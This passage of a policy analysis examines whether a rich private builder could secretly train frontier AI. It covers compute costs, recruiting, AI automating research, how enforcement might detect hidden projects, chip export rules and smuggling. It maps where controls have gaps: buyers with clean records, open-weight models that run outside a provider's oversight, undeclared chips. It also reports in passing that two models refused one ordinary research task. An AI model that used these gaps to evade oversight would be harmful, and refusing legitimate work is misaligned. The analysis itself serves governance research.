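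### Who could pay

Forbes listed 3,028 billionaires in 2025, of whom 15 had at least $100 billion. The number of large fortunes usually falls with their size in a regular way, known as a power law. A curve that passes through those two points is:

people with at least w billion dollars ≈ 3,028 × w^(−1.15)

This gives about 1,360 people with $2 billion and 210 with $10 billion. These figures are approximate, and the number of billionaires has probably grown since.

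Few people would or could spend their whole fortune on one project, because most of a great fortune is usually in company shares, and selling them quickly would lower their price. The table therefore shows how many people could pay for the project with a tenth of their fortune, and how many could with half. It also shows how many countries could build it for no more than 1% of annual economic output, based roughly on International Monetary Fund figures.

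| Project | Cost | People, using a tenth of their fortune | People, using half | Countries, using 1% of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rented run of 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | About 1,400 | Over 3,000 | Over 100 |
| The same run with research at OpenAI's ratio, or on a purpose-built site | $2 billion | About 100 | About 600 | 50 to 60 |
| Anthropic's compute spending for a year | $40 billion | Nobody on the 2025 list | About 20 | About five |

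The first row shows that well over a thousand people could rent enough chips for a run of the size Anthropic disclosed without spending more than a tenth of their wealth. The second row is more realistic for a builder who has to learn the methods or own the site, but it covers only one of those expenses. Paying for both would take about $4 billion, and the number of people who could do that within the same limit falls from 100 to fewer than 50.

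The last row matters to a builder who wants a system so far ahead of all others that it could prevail without anyone's help. That builder would have to outspend, year after year, companies whose customers and investors pay most of their bills. At $40 billion a year, a fortune of $80 billion would last two years. Epoch AI also finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, three years would cost $840 billion, more than any fortune on the 2025 list. A private fortune is therefore large enough to build systems that trail the leading ones, but not, by itself, to stay ahead of them for long.

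The table omits builders who hope to cause mass harm with an altered model, because the computation costs less than many people's savings. Some groups with violent aims have had far more money than that. US Senate investigators estimated that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had about $1 billion in assets. In principle, that would pay for five runs of 10^26 FLOP at today's prices.

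Running the finished model also costs money, and a builder who wants it to do a lot of work needs many copies. Renting a thousand chips around the clock at $2 an hour each costs about $17.5 million a year. Any billionaire could afford that, but it would strain the budgets of most criminal groups.

Governments collect tax revenue every year, whereas a private fortune may not be replaced once it is spent. The table does not show this advantage. Even a poor and isolated government can find the money for one run. The FBI says North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough for almost eight runs at $190 million each. But $2 an hour is the price cloud companies charge customers they are willing to serve, and North Korea would have to pay whatever a less scrupulous supplier asked.

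## Whether money can buy the designers and their know-how

Aum Shinrikyo's fortune would have paid for several AI training runs at today's prices, but the sect still had to find people who could build weapons. It assembled its own scientists, who spent about five years trying to kill on a large scale. No other rich private group has left such a full record of what its experts could and could not do.

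### The sect's scientists

*オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study based partly on interviews with members awaiting execution, describes the people who ran Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo had done graduate work on viruses at Kyoto University, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor. They came to the sect through yoga, meditation and an interest in the supernatural, and gave up their careers to live as monks. The sect's money paid for their laboratories but was not why they joined. In 1994 the sect tried to recruit experienced Russian chemical-weapons engineers but failed.

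The biological programme began in 1990. Members brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Nakagawa tested the liquid on more than 2,000 mice and still wasn't sure what he had, because a few died even though it had no visible toxic effect. A later attempt with anthrax used a vaccine strain and also harmed no one.

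Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* emphasizes tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing a job and can't easily write down. Endo was a virologist and had little of it for working with bacteria. Chemistry suited the sect better. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig explaining that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect made the nerve agent sarin in a laboratory, although Danzig and colleagues concluded that its purpose-built factory never produced any. On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 passengers and injuring more than 5,800, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice.

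Aum also had a remote site, a sheep station in Western Australia that it bought in 1993 hoping to find uranium for a nuclear weapon. Customs officers in Perth found chemicals in the members' luggage, and a court fined two members. The sect sold the station the next year without having come closer to a bomb. The land gave the sect privacy and perhaps ore, but it didn't provide anyone who knew how to enrich uranium.

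Police in Japan had several chances to stop the programmes. In November 1989, members murdered a lawyer who was investigating the sect, along with his wife and baby son, and left a sect badge in the flat. In 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around a building from which members were spraying their anthrax. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The sect had also won recognition as a religious corporation, which gave it legal protection from state interference.

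Danzig and colleagues call the police plainly lax, yet they found that even occasional investigations disrupted the sect's weapons work a lot. In 1990, police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police didn't know about them.

Secrecy also held the work back. A small inner circle did most of it, which reduced the risk of leaks but limited the available skills to those of its members. They reported to the leader, Shoko Asahara, and often exaggerated their progress to please him. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skill.

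### The scientists who met bin Laden

Al-Qaeda found experts more easily than materials. In August 2001, two retired scientists from Pakistan's nuclear programme met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, where they ran a charity. One specialized in reactors that make plutonium. Pakistani officials later told reporters that bin Laden claimed to have radioactive material from Uzbek militants and asked what he could do with it. The scientists replied that it would not make a nuclear bomb. They described the talks as academic. Pakistan detained them but brought no charges.

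Bin Laden didn't have to outbid an employer for that conversation. It didn't get him a weapon, because by the Pakistani account neither man knew how to build one alone, and al-Qaeda had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The two governments still took it very seriously. The head of the CIA flew to Islamabad to discuss it, and the United States put both men under sanctions.

### What carries over to software

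An AI engineer who visited a violent group could bring along the essential material, a model's weights. Those of DeepSeek-V3 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Copying them takes no skill, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. A bacteriologist can't hand over years of laboratory practice that way. The main reason not to take comfort from Aum's failures is that its members had to work out for themselves what other people already knew how to do, which someone who copies a model doesn't have to do.

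A team can also learn more easily from training a new model than from brewing a toxin. The training program measures the model's error at every step, so the team can often see within hours whether a change has helped, and the work doesn't risk poisoning them. Nakagawa never had such a clear measurement. A leader who can read those measurements is also harder to flatter than Asahara was.

Tacit knowledge matters more as training runs get bigger. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware. Its engineers had tools and habits for restarting quickly. A beginner with the same chips could spend much of the budget on stalled machines. Gopher's unexplained advantage over later models also suggests that the best teams know a good deal that they don't publish.

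Aum's experience is therefore more relevant to a builder who wants to train a large model from scratch in secret, because that builder needs experienced people and, like Asahara, has to decide how many of them to trust. It has little relevance to a builder who copies or alters a model.

### The market for designers

Estimates of how many people have the right skills depend on the work those people would do. Scher estimates tens of thousands, within a range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Far fewer people have made the main decisions in a very large training run. If 20 companies have completed such a run and each relied on 20 to 50 people for those decisions, there are 400 to 1,000 such people.

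Leading AI companies pay heavily to hire and keep staff. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer, The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher had turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million. Those were extreme cases, but The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 at around $1.5 million per employee.

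A builder might not need many designers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors. DeepSeek credited about 200 people with V3, including data annotators and business staff. In January 2026, Arcee, an American company with about 30 employees, released an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. It had trained the model from scratch in about six months for roughly $20 million. The model was well behind the frontier, and other companies helped with data and computing. Still, 30 people is a realistic team size for a builder that wants a capable model but doesn't need the best one.

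At $1.5 million each, a team of 30 costs $45 million a year. A team of 200 costs $300 million a year, more than the $190 million for a final training run of 10^26 FLOP. Recruits to a secret or illegal project would want extra pay for the risk and for doing work they could never put on a CV. A billionaire could triple the pay of a 30-person team and spend only $135 million a year.

Some researchers turn down even very large offers, at least for a time. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly declined an offer from Meta in 2025 that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. He joined Meta two months later. Researchers with that much choice can pick employers by what they would build and whom they would work with. This mainly hinders a builder with an openly malicious aim, since the project of a builder who means well might sound more principled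 than the recruit's current job.

Recruiting makes the project harder to keep secret, because everyone who refuses an offer knows about the project and has no stake in it. Suppose a recruiter approaches five people for each one who accepts, and that anyone who knows about the project has a 1% chance of telling an outsider within a year. These figures are invented to illustrate how fast the risk of a leak grows.

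| Size of the team | Chance that a member talks within a year | Chance that anyone approached talks within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 26% | 78% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% |

The last column assumes that the recruiter is honest about the project. If the project looks like an ordinary AI company, people who turn down the job have nothing to report, and many who accept may not know what they are working towards. Rank-and-file members of Aum helped staff its weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for.

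Outsiders might also notice which researchers have gone missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI, because the leading companies already publish little and a researcher who goes silent has usually just changed jobs. But rivals and reporters follow the best-known people closely. When two co-founders of Thinking Machines left for OpenAI in January 2026, the news was public the same day. A builder who wanted to avoid attention would have to hire able people who are less closely watched, and accept more mistakes.

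### Whether AI can replace the designers

A builder who could hand most of the work to AI would need neither the stars nor the 30 people. The research involves writing and running code, and what practitioners call taste: choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions. Models have been good at the coding for some time. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure part of taste separately in *TasteVal*.

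They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them. The model under test proposes experiments in words. A separate coding agent, always the same one, carries them out on a single H100 and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or five days. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. They then calculated:

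compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs ÷ chip time the model needs, for the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, while a human's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

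The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Measured without regard to chip time, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. The experts also accounted better for random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions to look for new ideas, and none contained a component that was missing from the published literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. A builder who only wants to catch up can make do with published ideas anyway.

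The tasks were simpler than real projects. Each had a quick, reliable score, used one chip and came with the problem already chosen. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of both models they tried fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the tasks resembled keeping 16,000 chips running, which is probably what an inexperienced team would struggle with most.

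METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar divide in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measure of how much work models can do, which rates each task by how long it takes people. In the original version, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models pick projects by asking them which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers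 preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

Results from inside a company are more dramatic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the estimate's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

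Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, some of the most valuable know-how in the field fits into a few paragraphs, and one well-placed recruit could memorize it and take it elsewhere. Scher likewise argues that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect.

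The acceleration Anthropic gets from using AI models in its research doesn't transfer directly to a newcomer. Anthropic's researchers already know which problems to give the models, and they have the chips to test the answers at full scale. A newcomer gets the models' labour without knowing how best to direct it. The acceleration also moves the frontier further from anyone who doesn't share in it.

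The strongest AI models a builder could use for this work run on their makers' computers, where the maker can refuse a request or notice a pattern in the requests. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, although it was ordinary research. Open-weight models can be run without this oversight but are less capable. If they are six months behind, and the three-month doubling holds, their multiplier is now about 0.6 and will pass that of the best human expert within another three months. A wealthy builder could then plausibly replace most of a 30-person team, keeping perhaps five people who know how to run a large cluster. In the invented example, that would cut the yearly chance of a leak from within the team from 26% to 5%.

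### Rules on where experts may work

Governments already restrict whom some experts may help, though not with this builder in mind. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work involved no American equipment. Several toolmakers withdrew their American staff within days. In May 2025, the department warned that Americans might also need a licence to help train an AI model for a company based in China or certain other countries, if they knew that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

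These rules depend on nationality, destination and purpose. They do not bind a French engineer outside the United States. They also do not bind an American who trains a general-purpose model for a private owner in a friendly country, as long as nobody mentions using it for weapons. A wider rule could require a licence for work on any training run above a compute threshold, wherever it takes place, but it would still bind only the citizens of countries that adopted it.

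According to press reports in early 2025, Chinese officials advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such travel limits make it harder for a foreign billionaire to hire in China. They would also help a government hide a forbidden project of its own, because staff who can't leave the country can't easily tell anyone abroad what they are doing.

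**Paying experts to stay.** Some evidence suggests that research grants for former Soviet weapons scientists, the precedent that MIRI's researchers cite, had the intended effect. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a study published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but better evidence is hard to find.

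Grants large enough to tempt a Russian physicist in 1994 would be far too small to tempt an AI researcher today. At $1.5 million a year each, supporting 1,000 people would cost $1.5 billion a year, and supporting 20,000 would cost $30 billion. Governments don't have to pay this now because frontier companies already employ these researchers and pay them very well. If a worldwide halt closed down frontier research, thousands of people with rare skills would lose their work at about the same time, as the Soviet scientists did, and a builder who ignored the halt would become one of the few employers left. Anyone planning a halt should therefore budget for the grants.

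### Finding the people who go anyway

Scher lists 28 measures for checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Most were designed for organisations that governments already know about.

| Purpose | Number of measures | Examples | Use against an unknown private builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations | Direct |
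| Watching declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, signed statements from staff | Small, except that it helps to track staff who leave |
| Checking what declared chips are doing | 5 | Review of training methods for anything new | Stops the builder from using monitored chips for the largest run |
| Keeping models and methods from spreading | 3 | Better security for weights and algorithms | Leaves recruits and thieves less to bring |

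For covert projects, Scher ranks whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second. Both could start immediately, as could interviews, but most methods of checking what chips are doing need years more research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also rated whistleblowers and interviews as likely to be effective, partly because they can reveal many kinds of violation.

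Scher models rewards for informants on the programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A hidden project may have no assets that a court can reach, so a government would have to promise a fixed sum instead of a share of penalties. The sum would have to be large if the informant is giving up a salary of several million dollars. The government would also have to protect informants from retaliation. Aum, for example, strangled a member who wanted to leave and knew about an earlier death.

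Existing protection for AI staff is narrower. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids large developers to punish employees who report catastrophic risks, but its main provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The law does not protect an engineer on an island outside American jurisdiction.

Sting operations would exploit the weakness in the builder's recruiting. If police officers sometimes pose as researchers looking for work, or as owners of chips to rent, the builder risks being caught each time it approaches someone. Stings needn't catch many people to have an effect, because fear of them would also disrupt recruiting. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor", referring to Aum's closing of its laboratories in 1990. Officers could also entrap people who would otherwise have done nothing, so courts would have to watch these operations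 closely.

Tracking every expert would be harder to justify and would probably achieve less. Scher estimates that making frontier research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If the number of people fell by the same proportion, between 200 and 2,000 of 20,000 researchers would carry on. Even 200 could staff six projects of Arcee's size. Criminal law would slow the field far more than one rich builder, who needs only a few dozen people willing to break it.

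All of these measures assume that people do the work. Scher thinks AI may be doing all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only computing power, and no disaffected engineer could report it. For this reason, Scher considers undeclared data centres the most difficult problem. AI systems are easy to copy and hard to find, though monitoring them raises fewer objections than monitoring people. Evidence from TasteVal and METR suggests that AI isn't yet doing all of the research, but rules on people are likely to work better in the next few years than later.

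### Restricting the research itself

A government could instead try to stop new methods from appearing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested whether limits on hardware alone could do this. This study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 listed 36 improvements in pretraining and worked out from the original papers how much computation each had taken to develop. About half the innovations had needed fewer than eight H100s, and a limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019 would also have ruled out only about half. The models in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. That much computation now costs about $76.

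The true figures are higher, because papers seldom report failed experiments and some of these ideas later needed much larger trials to show that they worked at scale. Barnett also had no access to the methods of closed companies. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the amount required rose about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical one in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a strict limit would start to hinder such work. Researchers short of chips might respond by looking for ideas that need fewer of them, which would help a small secret project more than anyone.

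Barnett concludes that compute limits need support from other measures, such as legal ones. Eight H100s cost about $250,000, which a university department can afford. A law against the half of these discoveries that compute limits don't stop would have to restrict academic freedom, including what people in ordinary university laboratories may study, teach and publish.

American policy has mostly favored open publication of research. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify whatever it must keep secret. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because American law treats such information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Even there, enforcement has limits. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about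 the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

Restrictions can also drive away the people they are meant to keep. The United States revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism and let him leave five years later for China, where he built up its missile programme. In a survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, conducted after a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage, 61% of those who replied had thought about leaving the country. A government that questions AI researchers about their work and movements could lose some of them to the places it is worried about.

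Supporters of restrictions can point out that universities already accept review boards for experiments on people, and that a ban could apply only to work on more capable general-purpose systems. Scher deliberately leaves open where to draw that line, and warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even an honest reviewer would find the line hard to draw, because an idea's effects are hard to foresee. The inventors of the transformer presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and a review board would very likely have approved it.

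## Whether purchases of chips and cloud computing can be controlled

Chips are easier to regulate than ideas, because customs officers can count them and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. It uses lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory.

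In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. A very rich AI builder therefore has to buy chips, rent them or take over somebody else's.

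### From the factory to the data centre

A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone trains a model on it.

| Stage | Who has the chip | Who normally knows where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC, working for a designer such as Nvidia | TSMC and the designer |
| Testing and packaging | TSMC or a specialist contractor | The contractor and the designer |
| Assembly into servers | A server maker | The server maker, and the designer if it sold the chip directly |
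| Sale | A server maker, distributor or cloud company | The seller, the buyer and, for an export, customs officers who see the declared destination |
| Installation | The data centre's operator | The operator and the chip's owner |
| Resale or relocation | A new owner or site | The parties to the deal, and a government if the deal needs a licence |

Chips are easiest to track at the start of the supply chain, where a few companies handle every chip. Tracking becomes much harder after the first sale, because the chip's designer may know only its own customer. Someone building AI in secret would buy chips at that point or later.

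Investigators can still learn a good deal from public information about who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

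An inspector who knows who owns the chips may still not know which building they are in. Epoch has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. The hypothetical project would need 29,000 H100s for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. That is 0.14% of the total of 20.2 million chips, so a register that was 99.8% complete could still miss all of them.

### Three tasks for a control system

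Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that if anyone has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be controlled. They divide the work into three tasks.

- **Stopping uncontrolled acquisition.** Inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Governments normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and a factory that inspectors cannot track has to stop production.
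- **Finding hidden capacity.** Investigators look for chips that buyers already had when the agreement began and did not declare.
- **Keeping declared capacity within the rules.** Inspectors watch the monitored data centres with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and they repeat some of the declared computations to check them. If they still have doubts, they can cut the power.

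As better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, hidden capacity becomes much harder to find, because a small site looks like many other buildings. Tracking new chips avoids this problem because inspectors follow each one individually, although diverting enough chips for a small project does become easier. The best argument for starting with sales is that if governments control every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

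Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and found that they focus mostly on declared capacity. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations. Only two would require cloud providers to check their customers, and only two would use financial intelligence. The lack of financial intelligence in the others seems a serious gap if the builder is a private person, who would have to pay about $900 million for 29,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

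The study considers only whether enforcement is technically possible. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge may cause controls to fail sooner. It also excludes the graphics chips in ordinary home computers. Its system would require a large change in trade law, because governments would refuse sales to outsiders by default. Under current American law, a sale abroad needs no licence unless a rule covers the destination, the buyer or the use.

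### What American law restricts

The United States can regulate chips from a Taiwanese factory because they are made with American software and equipment. The current controls come mainly from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect on November 19, 2026, before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

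According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries on three official lists, including China, which is on the list of countries under an American arms embargo. The rule extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment.

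Exporters also need a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an arms embargo, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, even if the chips are going somewhere else.

A licence requirement can still allow sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The rule limits total shipments of each product to half of what American customers receive and requires the buyer to screen remote users.

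Under older American rules, exporters need a licence to supply almost anything, anywhere in the world, if they know the buyer will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules cover nuclear weapons and missiles. None of these rules applies to a general-purpose AI system merely because it might escape control or help its owner seize power.

The table shows how the rules apply to several buyers who each want 29,000 chips, if none is on a blacklist and the seller knows of no plan to make weapons.

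| Buyer | Site | Does the seller need an American licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A private American | United States | No, because a domestic sale is not an export |
| A private European | A country on none of the lists | No |
| A private European | Singapore | Yes |
| An American company | Singapore | No, but the exporter has to report the sale |
| A company with a Chinese parent | Any foreign country | Yes |
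| A government under an arms embargo | Its own territory | Yes |

Export rules leave some countries unrestricted, including most of Europe, and a private buyer could lawfully order the chips for a site in one of them. The rules are a serious obstacle to an embargoed government, but they would barely affect a rich buyer with a clean record and no Chinese parent company.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have come closer to covering this buyer. It set up a worldwide licensing system with exceptions for close allies and small orders, so a private buyer outside those allied countries would probably have needed a licence for 29,000 chips. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it rescinded the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that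 the rescission also removed the export classification for model weights.

A billionaire might instead design a chip and pay a factory to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to vet designers they do not know. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is for AI data centres, and therefore controlled, unless they can establish otherwise. The November rule makes this presumption harder to rebut for designers from restricted countries. A private designer from an unrestricted country would face more questions than an ordinary buyer of Nvidia's chips, but could still sell or ship the finished chips to many places.

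### Renting instead of buying

For years, a company that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that renting out computing power was not an export. The bureau confirmed this in 2014.

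The November rule narrows that exemption. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious warning signs. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

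The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take about ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP but only 38 days for one of 10^24. The limit therefore makes it hard for a restricted company to train a frontier model from scratch on rented chips, but it leaves plenty of capacity for modifying an open-weight model.

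Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters also have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners from the restricted places. These know-your-customer duties mainly concern who owns the customer. A private American or European could rent 29,000 chips without triggering the new licence requirement.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order on which the reporting requirement was based.

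Governments could probably regulate rentals more effectively than purchases. A cloud company keeps possession of its chips, sees how heavily a customer uses them and can close the account. Once somebody has bought chips and shipped them to a private site, the seller can no longer do any of this. Strict rules for cloud companies alone might therefore push a rich builder to buy chips, which would cost several times as much as renting them for a single run.

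### The record of enforcement

There is no reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is almost five times the 29,000 chips in the hypothetical, and even 10,000 chips could complete the same training run in less than a year.

Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At the 2025 price of an H100, that is about 5,000 chips. In March 2026, the department charged three people with illegally transferring American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), citing NBC. If the charges are true, the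 three moved goods worth well over twice as much as the chips the hypothetical builder needs.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged chip smuggling for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

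Senators wanted to know how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing them to China, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no number. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that the most important aim of the hearings was to find out how many Nvidia chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies by any route, and that Huang did not provide this information. According to McGuire, Huang said he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed and could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to.

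Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. McGuire writes that it then had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and that it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because it was a Singapore company on paper. In June 2025, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies not to supply, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

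Investigators have yet to determine whether Nvidia knew of any wrongdoing, but the published facts show two weaknesses in the controls. Checking the buyer's nationality did not reveal that Megaspeed had hardly any money or history, though a simple question about its business might have. One supplier's refusal to sell also had little effect while others kept selling. Closer questioning might not stop a billionaire, who could show where the money came from.

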